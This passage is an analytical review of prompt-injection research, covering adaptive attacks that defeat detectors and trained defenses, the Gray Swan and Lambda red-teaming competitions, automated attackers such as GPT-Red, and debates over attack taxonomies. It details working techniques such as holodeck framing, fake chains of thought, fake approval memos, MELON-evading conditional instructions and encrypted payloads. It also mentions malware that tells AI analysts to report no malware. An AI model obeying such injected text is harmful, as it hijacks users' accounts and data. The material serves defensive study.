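The researchers used four attack methods, each of which repeats a cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them, keeping the best and trying again. The gradient method uses a model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to replace. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model improves by trial and error. In the search method, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a competition with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the researchers chose the methods they thought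 most likely to succeed.

#### Defenses in the prompt

Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defenses. The search method raised the rates above 95% for both. One successful attack presented the hostile action as a step that the assistant had to complete before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request does little to stop this attack, because the hostile action appears to be part of fulfilling that request.

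The third prompting defense, RPO, adds a prompt automatically tuned against known jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning defeated it 98% of the time, and the gradient method did so 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without the prompting defenses.

#### Training on known attacks

StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers matter most to the dispute about taxonomies because they train models to resist attacks generated in advance. Reinforcement learning broke StruQ in every case tested and reached a 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense. MetaSecAlign reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search method reached 96%.

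MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama-3.3-70B, so Nasr and colleagues could compare it with the original. On their own selection of AgentDojo scenarios, training reduced the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%, but that of search attacks only from 100% to 96%. Training also raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

#### Detectors and hidden checks

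The researchers also tested four detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The search method received each detector's confidence score as feedback. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. Reinforcement learning produced attacks that let the model repeat the key but still redefined its task. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions, the instruction behind them probably came from the untrusted text.

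The table covers the defenses the researchers tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

| Defense | Static attack success | Search success | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
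| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard was more resistant, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. MELON and PIGuard fit the usual summary of this paper, that defenses which look perfect on fixed attacks collapse under adaptive ones. But the static column shows that Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely helped Gemini 2.5 Pro even against the fixed attack.

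#### People against programs

The human competition and the search method had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search method succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search method. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. A defense that survives automated search may still fail against a large group of people, but these figures do not show that a typical person is a better attacker than the search method.

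### What the attacker needs to know

With Llama-3.3-70B as the target, the search method got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defense, just by using feedback on which attempts failed. When the researchers gave it MELON's paper and code, it soon found a better approach, an instruction that tells the agent to behave normally if its task is to summarize. This raised the success rate to 95%.

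A conditional attack beat MELON, which is why Chang and colleagues include conditional attacks in their taxonomy. A designer who had gone through such a taxonomy might have spotted the weakness before an attacker did.

Seeing a model's private reasoning also helps an attacker only somewhat. At Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), using 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools for two unrelated purposes. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to log vital signs. The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and their best attacks. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked another copy of itself, the target resisted in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 61% when the attacker could see it.

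So the first premise needs only an attacker who can make repeated attempts and see the results. That is easy with a public chatbot or a detector that anyone can download. It is harder with a company's private email assistant. Anthropic makes this point in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on pre-release tests of the model, noting that real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they are attacking and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

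Attackers can get around part of this problem by practicing on other models. For its coding tests, Anthropic took an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that had been optimized on earlier models in 40 scenarios, and ran it against Opus 5 in the same scenarios. The tool succeeded at least once in 13 of them. Because the scenarios were the same, this is weaker evidence about an attacker who has never seen the target's setup.

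### Are defenses strongest against familiar attacks?

The second premise is difficult to test directly, because developers rarely publish detection rates for both the classes they trained on and the ones they left out. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful substitute by comparing three attacks of increasing flexibility. The "combined" attack joins several well-known tricks in a fixed template. The "direct" attack just states what the attacker wants. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrites the request using ten named strategies, such as presenting it as an author's note or a system update. If all of these fail, the model revises its attempts, making them subtler if they were blocked and more forceful if they were ignored.

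The table gives averages over 13 datasets, with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the target. The last column shows how well the system did its ordinary work without an attack.

| Defense | Combined attack success | Direct attack success | Adaptive attack success | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 56% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 11% | 86% | 74% |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 4% | 21% | 58% |
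| DataFilter | 22% | 37% | 58% | 63% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 50% | 92% | 74% |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 26% | 45% | 55% |
| PromptGuard | 25% | 30% | 92% | 66% |
| AttentionTracker | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 27% | 79% | 72% |

The familiar tricks make an attack more effective when there is no defense, but against five of the eight defenses they make it less effective than a plain request. In one set of question-answering tasks, PromptGuard stopped every combined attack but let 24% of direct attacks and all of the adaptive ones succeed. This is what the second premise predicts, because the tricks help the detector recognize the attack.

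Defenses can also perform best on familiar benchmarks. PromptGuard, PIGuard and DataSentinel reduced attack success to 0% on Open-Prompt-Injection, one of the older benchmarks, but none came close to that on Geng and colleagues' own tasks. Fomin's held-out tests suggest that whether a detector was trained on a dataset may matter more than whether it was trained on a class of attack, so the second premise would be safer with "attacks like those in its training data" in place of "classes on its list".

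SecAlign++ and AttentionTracker resisted the adaptive attack best, but both reduced the system's performance on its normal tasks. AttentionTracker flagged so many harmless documents that performance fell to 15%. The target model was also weak and followed almost any injected instruction that got past the defenses, so it added almost no protection of its own.

#### When the attack stops being an instruction

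Geng and colleagues also tried an attack that falls outside every list of prompt injections. When a user asks a question about some documents, an attacker can plant false information in them to produce a wrong answer. The planted text needn't contain any instruction, so an injection detector may have nothing to find. The attack worked 81% of the time both without a defense and with PIGuard, and 74% of the time with PromptGuard.

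Under the definition of prompt injection used here, much of this is disinformation, which is a different problem. But the attacker has little reason to care about that distinction. This suggests a limit on any taxonomy of injections, because blocking every class of attack in it would still leave the victim with wrong answers.

### What a working alternative costs

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues' search for alternative attacks typically needed only 14 to 46 queries to break the defended versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro when it succeeded. GPT-5 Mini was harder to break. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked against it, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without an added defense and in 47% to 81% with one, after a median of 38 to 110 queries. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the average number of queries needed.

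The humans' success rates are a less reliable measure of the effort an attack takes. On one scenario with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. On another, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the organizers added PromptGuard. A detector like PromptGuard is unlikely to have made the model more vulnerable, so differences in who took part and how much they had practiced probably affected these figures.

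Geng and colleagues' attacker was Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Finding a way past most of the defenses in their table therefore required little money or expertise.

By late 2026, the effort needed for a successful attack depended heavily on the target. Kurakin and colleagues gave their group of agents up to 320 attempts at each scenario. The table shows how many scenarios the group broke when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, their strongest attacker.

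| Target | Broken within 150 attempts | Broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The last three are open models, and even the weakest attacker in the study broke them in more than 90% of scenarios. The weaker attackers, the three Gemini Flash models, broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. An alternative can therefore exist but be hard to find, at least for an attacker who lacks a model as good as the target. That protection may not last, because models as strong as today's best attacker will eventually be common.

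These figures probably overstate the danger to users. The researchers removed Google's external defenses and counted any unrelated action as a success, even a harmless one, because they were testing whether the model could distinguish legitimate instructions from injected ones. In a smaller test, they turned on the external defenses and used harmful goals from AgentDojo. An attacker based on GLM-5.3 then succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

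Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which about 6,000 prompt injection attempts all failed. He accepted that training seems to make these attacks much harder but warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. If the attempts were a random sample, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But they came only from the attackers who took part, so they are a poor guide to what a determined specialist could do.

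### Is the list to blame?

Defenses that don't use a list of attack classes survived no better than those that do, which suggests that the lists did not cause these failures. Data Sentinel and MELON, which look for changes in a model's behavior, both failed. So did Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which only make the user's request easier to recognize. PIGuard, a detector trained on known attacks, held up better than any other defense in the AgentDojo table.

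*The Attacker Moves Second* is weak evidence against taxonomies, because the 12 defenses it tested differ in so many ways that the study can't isolate the effect of sorting attacks into classes. Most of them stayed fixed while the attacker kept trying, and most relied on a model to judge hostile text. Either trait could explain why they failed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups, every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked replies before users received them, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

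That result concerns only leaks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that designs that restrict an agent's actions need their own adaptive tests.

The attacks that succeeded mostly used new wordings or combinations of known techniques. Most of the reinforcement-learning attacks on the trained models impersonated system instructions. The search method tried encodings, other languages, fake system logs and false claims that the task was complete, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks. PIAtlas already has a class for each of these techniques, which suggests that adding more classes would not have stopped the attacks.

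This finding limits the objection to taxonomies, but it also weakens the case for them, since familiar techniques in new wordings were enough to break the defenses. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalize, and that developers need to generate new attacks against the model as it trains. Developers who follow this advice can still use a taxonomy to decide where to look for those attacks, but not to decide when to stop looking.

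The three-team trial proposed earlier would help settle whether taxonomies help or hurt defenses if its final attackers also adapted to each model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) could be extended to test this. It trains a defense on six named kinds of attack, tests it on five others, and then runs six adaptive methods against it on 40 cases. Adding a copy trained on unsorted attacks would show whether the taxonomy changed how the defense handled adaptive attacks.

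#### Detectors that can be beaten may still be useful

Nasr and colleagues still see detectors as a useful but limited part of a larger defense, because detectors are easy to install and can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

Suppose that in the five-class model, 95% of attackers repeat old attacks in the usual proportions, while the other 5% use the sixth class. When the company improves its detection of encoded text, the share of all attacks that the detector misses falls from 9.9% to 7.1%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the 5% who adapted now account for more than half of the misses. If those attackers are also the most likely to steal something valuable, a company that relies on the overall miss rate will overestimate its safety.

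### What developers now report

Developers have started to publish results against adaptive attackers, but not all consistently. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score, 0.963, for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 covered four settings with an attacker that revised its attempts. A buyer who compared the headline figures would be comparing a static test with an adaptive one.

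Tests described as "adaptive" also vary widely in strength. *MINE* (2026) describes a defense that filters suspicious passages out of documents, and tests it against an attack designed with full knowledge of the filter. The attacker plants two passages on the document's own topic, one near each end, to get two chances of getting past the filter. This attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one dataset and 23.20% on another. But the researchers designed the attack once and tested every defense on the same documents. An attacker who revised the passages after each failure might do considerably better.

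An attacker's success can depend as much on the number of attempts as on the choice of attack. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a limited coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes.

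Claude Opus 5 did much better than its predecessors, but the same gap remains. The table shows Anthropic's results with extended reasoning, where the model generates a long chain of reasoning before acting. Attackers had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario and 10 at each browser scenario. The safeguards in the first two rows are probes that inspect incoming text for injections. In the browser, Anthropic also added a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

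| Setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The attacker succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts but broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, nearly a third. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have broken about 27. It broke fewer because some scenarios resisted every attempt while others failed repeatedly.

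The probe results support Nasr and colleagues' modest view of detectors. Against coding attacks, the probes reduced the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. The table does not show how well they would do against an attacker who had practiced on them.

Robustness in one setting may not carry over to another. Against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, 0.45% of attacks succeeded in coding and 29.7% in the browser, though the attackers and the number of attempts differed. As with Anthropic's earlier problem with pasted text, a list of techniques alone would not reveal this difference. An attacker who failed in coding would have good reason to try the browser.

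### Lists that change with the attacks

A defender can respond to adaptation by updating its list of known attacks. Google says it continually looks for new attacks on its Workspace products, partly through teams of human testers, and catalogues them so that it can deploy defenses before attackers use these methods.

Kurakin and colleagues provide some evidence from the attacker's side. Their agents can draw on a database of attack strategies, each with a short description and examples of past successes. When a successful attack matches none of these strategies, a language model adds a new entry. The database is therefore a simple taxonomy that grows as new kinds of attack succeed. The table shows the share of scenarios in which an attack on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded within 150 attempts.

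| Attacker | No stored strategies | Fixed list made earlier | Empty list, updated during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The fixed list, which came from attacks on an older Gemini model, tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but made almost no difference to the stronger one. A list that started empty and grew during the test helped both. Some of this advantage must come from learning about the actual target, since the fixed list was based on a different model. The evidence is limited to two attackers and one target, but it suggests that a list of old attacks mainly helps attackers who couldn't have thought of them, and that even experts can benefit from a record of what has just worked.

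OpenAI has gone further by training an attacking model, GPT-Red, at the same time as the models it attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in the paper, *GPT-Red*, that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in any limited dataset. In each round, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as stealing simulated private data, and a place to plant text, such as one search result. It tries attacks on the defending model and submits its best. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal without breaking the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Both models learn from the result, so an attack that earned a reward earlier in training may no longer do so.

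GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red succeeded more often than human participants in scenarios from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. One of its attacks imitated the defending model's reasoning, including a made-up policy, and the model treated that reasoning as its own.

The benefit to the defender is less clear. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher ones for attacks that came through tools or outside content. Anthropic tested the same model on 1,130 human-written attacks from a later competition, all of which had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version,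 and a 20.8% chance against GPT-5.5. Anthropic is a competitor, and its own Opus 5 had the best score, at 2.0%. Still, the result suggests that training against an automated attacker that keeps changing can leave a model almost as vulnerable as before to human-written attacks.

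## When an attack counts as new, and what red-teaming has found

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition, but in Anthropic's test, attacks from a later competition sometimes worked on it. The later competitors may have found something new, or Anthropic's set may just have been harder. The answer depends partly on what "new" means, and people who argue about taxonomies use the word in at least four senses.

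### Four senses of "new"

Suppose an attacker wants to rework the supplier's email, which cites a payment policy and asks the assistant to forward last month's invoices.

| What is new | Change to the email | Defense it may get past |
|---|---|---|
| The string | "Payment policy notice" becomes "Notice of payment policy" | A blocklist of exact texts |
| The variant | A tax audit replaces the payment policy | A detector that learned the vocabulary of the old pretext |
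| The combination | The audit claim goes inside a fake system tag, with the request in Base64 | Defenses that each expect one trick at a time |
| The class | The email wins compliance by some means that the taxonomy doesn't describe | Any defense that developers built class by class |

Whether an attack escapes existing classes therefore depends on whether the claim is about what a detector catches or what a taxonomy can classify. A detector trained on payment-policy emails may well miss the tax-audit version, even though both emails would fall under social engineering in PIAtlas. So a person who says that attackers always leave the list and a person who says that every attack is already on it may agree about all the facts.

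A new string is sometimes enough to turn a failed attack into a successful one. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a 2026 competition that the cloud computing company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. About 9% of the winning attacks were nearly identical to one that failed. In one pair, the winning attack asked for "the main differences" between two things and the failed one asked for "the difference". No taxonomy could usefully separate those two, and a defender who had tested only the failed attack would have believed the system was safe.

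Whether a class is new also depends on whether the taxonomy sorts attacks by technique or by goal. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) discusses a malware sample that the security company Check Point found in June 2025. The program contained text telling any AI analyst to ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The injection failed against the models that Check Point tried. Its technique was as old as Goodside's translation prompt, but its goal, corrupting a security tool's verdict, was unusual. The sample might therefore need a new class in a taxonomy sorted by goal, but it would fit an existing class in one sorted by technique.

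### HackAPrompt and the missing full stop

HackAPrompt, a public competition in 2023, produced an early example of a method the organizers had not listed. Competitors had to make a model print an exact phrase. ChatGPT kept adding a full stop, which spoiled the answer. Some competitors padded their prompts with thousands of characters so that the model ran out of room before it could add the full stop. The organizers called this context overflow and put it in their catalogue of techniques.

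Context overflow would probably fall under output coercion in PIAtlas, since the padding controls how the reply ends. But a defender who had read that class's definition beforehand would have been unlikely to think of padding. A broad taxonomy can often classify a surprising attack afterwards even if it didn't help anyone anticipate it.

The example is modest evidence about security because the trick solved a problem that the game's rules created. An attacker trying to steal invoices rarely cares about a full stop.

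### The Gray Swan competition

Red-teaming later turned to agents. Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes, and Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In the 41 scenarios, agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

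The participants had advantages that real attackers often lack. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. The organizers also had the vendors' external filters switched off where possible, so the results concern the models themselves.

#### What a steady supply of successes means

The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Growth didn't slow, as it should have if the attackers had been using up a fixed supply of weaknesses.

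Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack as a duplicate only if an identical text had already targeted the same model in the same scenario. An attack with one extra comma therefore counted as another attack, and so did the same text sent to a second model. The 8,648 successes may include repeated strings, and the total doesn't show how many are new in any stronger sense. A competitor could keep adding successes at a steady rate indefinitely by changing the names in one good template, so the straight line isn't evidence of a steady supply of new kinds of attack.

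Some competitors apparently did something like this. For several models, the curve steepened after a few thousand attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

#### One template in 21 scenarios

To find such templates, the researchers used a text encoder to link very similar successful attacks. They kept the groups that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest contained 63 attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In each of these attacks, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation, a "holodeck", and supplied a fake control panel with instructions for running it.

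A single participant wrote all 63, so the most versatile attack in the competition came from one person's idea. Each of the next three groups also came from a single participant, a different one each time.

The holodeck attacks were hardly a new class, since fictional framing was familiar long before the competition. Dziemian and colleagues' list of strategies includes presenting a task as a simulation or game, which participants tried 9,263 times with a 3.7% success rate, close to the average. The holodeck attacks differed by combining the fiction with something that looked like a privileged control interface. A defender with "fictional framing" on a checklist could have tested dozens of ordinary role-play prompts without trying anything close to that combination.

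#### How the 27 strategies came about

The competition had no list of strategies when it began. Dziemian and colleagues derived one afterwards, mostly with AI models:

1. One model read each attack that a participant had submitted for judging and described up to eight strategies in it, which produced over 150,000 descriptions.
2. An encoder and a clustering algorithm grouped the descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters.
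3. A model read ten examples from each cluster and wrote a name and a summary.
4. Another model condensed the clusters into a short list, which the researchers checked by hand and settled at 27.

They then applied the 27 labels to all the attempts, successful or not. Attempts averaged about four labels each. The table shows a selection.

| Strategy | Attempts using it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
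| Fake chain of thought (text that imitates the model's reasoning) | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Fake system prompt | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| Arguing that the action is justified | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Encoded or obfuscated text | 24,829 | 3.4% |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Redefining real words | 34,273 | 1.9% |
| Emotional manipulation | 1,152 | 1.6% |

This list describes well what people tried, but it doesn't test whether attacks fall outside existing classes, because the researchers made the classes from the same attacks they then labeled. When they condensed nearly 1,000 clusters to 27, a strange method that one participant had used three times could have been merged into a larger cluster or dropped. The rarest strategy that remained has 1,152 uses. A procedure like this is bound to lose rare inventions, which matter most in a search for new classes.

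The success rates are weak evidence of which attacks are dangerous. For 24 of the 27 strategies, they lie between 3.0% and 4.3%, partly because each attempt counts toward several rows. The rates varied much more between models, from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Individual attacks differed even more. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5. The labels on those 44 attacks don't obviously explain why they worked so well. The reason may be the particular combination of techniques, or skill in writing.

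#### The 2026 rounds

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the open model Beam, lists five more rounds of Gray Swan's competition in 2026, held in the first quarter, April, June, July and August.

Gray Swan also used techniques from the competition to train Shade, an automated attacker, and Reflection commissioned a test of Beam with it. Shade had up to 200 attempts at each of 85 indirect-injection scenarios. Single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could succeed in most scenarios. Reflection's own test used one fixed message, in which the attacker poses as the user and asks the agent to do a task first. The message succeeded in 3.1% of cases on a version of AgentDojo, and in 0.3% after Reflection added a short warning to the agent's instructions.

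Shade's results suggest that known techniques can still threaten Beam, since its training drew on techniques that people had already used. The results don't rule out that Shade also produced new ones. A company that looked only at the fixed test might conclude that old attacks no longer work and that only a new class could threaten Beam.

### Attacks that travel between scenarios

Lambda's competition is better evidence of what attacks have in common, because its final stage used scenarios the competitors had not seen. Each of 22 teams built an attacking agent and a defending agent on the same small open model. The attacker could revise its text after every round, while the defender started each round with no memory of the previous one. The teams practiced on ten public scenarios, and the organizers then ran their agents on 21 private ones. These final runs produced 1,433 winning attacks.

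The organizers sorted the winners into ten clusters. Four clusters, containing 664 attacks (46%), each worked in several scenarios and together covered 14. One of the four was the fake pre-approval, which cites an invented memo or approval code and asks the agent to process the request automatically. It got a false expense claim past one agent and an order 50 times too large past another. A defender who sorts attacks by the business they target would see two unrelated incidents. The other six clusters were each confined to one scenario, so Lambda sensibly claims only that a large share of attacks transfer.

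One battle shows how a new combination of familiar elements can succeed where its parts fail. The defending agent was deciding whether to accept a research paper whose score was too low. A polite rebuttal failed, as did a bare message from the "system" announcing updated criteria. In the tenth round, the attacker sent the same override written as an official notice from the review committee, with an upload error as a plausible reason for the change, and the agent accepted the paper.

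The design of the attackers also mattered. Two teams moved at least 13 places in the rankings between the public and private scenarios. The team that fell had built an agent that recognized the type of scenario and chose a specialized attack for it. The team that rose had given its agent a list of general attack mechanisms to choose from as it went. These are only two teams, but the list of general mechanisms seems to have been more useful in unfamiliar scenarios than a list of familiar situations.

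### What OpenAI's automated attackers found

Automated attackers could in principle search more widely than people do, but according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, earlier systems often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. Even a random string is new, so the difficulty is finding attacks that are both new and effective.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) reports "a new class of prompt-injection attacks" and strategies that had appeared neither in the company's human red-teaming campaign nor in outside reports. OpenAI found them with an attacker trained by trial and error against the agent in its Atlas browser. Before settling on an attack, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, read the agent's simulated reasoning and actions, and revise. This gave it an advantage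 over outsiders, who can't see the agent's reasoning. OpenAI then retrained the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it.

OpenAI published an example in which an attacker plants an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the letter without the user's knowledge. The demonstration is alarming, and the attacker's goal is imaginative. But the example doesn't establish a new class of attack, because an ordinary email that redirects an assistant to another task is the textbook case of indirect injection.

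OpenAI also says that its attacker could steer an agent through harmful workflows of tens or hundreds of steps, while most earlier automated attackers had triggered only a single action or a fixed piece of text. That may be the main advance, and it has more to do with how much an attack can accomplish than with how it gets the model to comply. The undisclosed attacks could still include new techniques. OpenAI has an understandable reason to keep them private, but this prevents outsiders from checking its claim that they are new against any taxonomy. Whether an attack qualifies as "absent from our campaign and from outside reports" also depends on how widely OpenAI looked and how similar two attacks had to be to count as the same.

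#### The fake chain of thought

Outsiders can examine a case from OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red. Its best-known attack is the fake chain of thought, in which the planted text imitates the target's reasoning. OpenAI called this a novel class of direct injection when it announced GPT-Red in July 2026.

The technical paper is more careful. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues say that the attack was novel when GPT-Red independently discovered it, and that Ye and colleagues also found it. Gray Swan's human competitors were using it around the same time, in late 2025, in the 13,878 attempts in the table above. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies.

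Whether the attack is a new class depends on the taxonomy. Gray Swan's list gives it its own entry. In PIAtlas it would fit under structural spoofing, because the attacker changes the apparent source of the text, much as a fake system tag does. On that view the attack is a variant of earlier forgeries that imitates the model instead of the developer or the user.

The fine distinction was the useful one for defenders, because a checklist that marked spoofing as "covered" for GPT-5.1 would have been badly wrong about fake reasoning, one form of spoofing. GPT-5.1 had substantial training to rank instructions by source, yet it resisted only 5.2% of the fake-reasoning attacks in OpenAI's direct-injection test. GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

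#### How GPT-Red came to vary its attacks

GPT-Red began with crude attacks, such as telling the target to ignore its previous instructions, and developed more elaborate ones only later in training. In early experiments with a single defending model, it tended to settle on one narrow class of attack. Training it against several defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's particular weakness. When Wallace and colleagues tried the attacks found against each of nine defenders on the other eight, many didn't work. This variety came from the range of opponents, without anyone giving GPT-Red a taxonomy for the purpose.

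According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in OpenAI's replica of the 2025 competition, compared with 13% for the human participants. But a high success rate does not measure inventiveness, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

### Encrypted instructions

In attacks reported in August 2026, the attackers encrypted the hostile instruction. A detector that inspects the incoming text receives meaningless characters, and the agent later decrypts the instruction with a key.

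This attack appears to belong to a familiar class, judging by how it disguises the command. PIAtlas includes obfuscation, Gray Swan's list includes encoded or obfuscated text, and McHugh puts encoding under "concealment". Attackers were also widely using ciphers against models before August. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published in May 2026, tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise both input and output text, and some of the 28 combined several strategies. Those were jailbreaks rather than injections, but the disguise is the same.

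Encrypted text is harder to filter than Base64 because it requires a key. A filter can try the common encodings and read the result, but it cannot read properly encrypted text without the key. If the key comes in the same message, a filter could in principle decrypt the text, but it would have to detect that decryption is needed and then carry out the steps. If the key comes from somewhere else, such as a second document, a filter that checks one document at a time cannot decrypt the text.

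An attack that encrypts its instructions is probably best described as a new variant of an old class that defeats the class's usual defense. PIAtlas would not add a seventh class for it, because obfuscation already covers the mechanism. But a vendor whose product decodes Base64 could truthfully claim to address obfuscation, and a buyer worried about encrypted instructions would learn nothing from that claim. The buyer should ask whether anything checks the text after the agent decrypts it, or whether the agent may act on text that the filter couldn't read.

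### Are new attacks made of old parts?

Most of these cases fit the hypothesis that attackers have a limited set of skills and mostly recombine them, rather than keep inventing new classes of attack. If so, a defender who trained a model on the individual skills could hope that it would resist combinations that were not in its training data.

Attacks often combine several techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) distinguishes basic techniques ("primitives") from composites of two or more. Some primitives carry the harmful request and can work alone, while others only strengthen an attack, for example by adding a persona or an appeal to false authority. In the Rome experiment, Giarrusso and colleagues gave most conversations more than one label, and role play appeared as part of a combination 331 times.

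McHugh, whose company Preamble sells AI security, goes further and argues that attackers win by recombining components. McHugh's model has seven of them:

- the carrier, an innocent-looking host such as a bug report
- the delivery route
- the concealment
- the context-break, which makes the model think that a new instruction has begun
- the privilege escalation, which gets the model to do something it otherwise wouldn't
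- the payload, which states what the attacker wants
- the return channel, by which results reach the attacker

One of McHugh's example attacks succeeded in an authorized test of a group of agents that manage customer accounts. The attacker disguised the message as an internal task, claimed that an authorized diagnostic was under way, and asked for a customer's record. The request replaced the customer's number with a fragment of database code that is true for every customer. A detector for either hostile prompts or database attacks would miss the other part of the attack. Both techniques were well known, but the combination could still get past a defender who had prepared for each.

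#### A small stock allows many attacks

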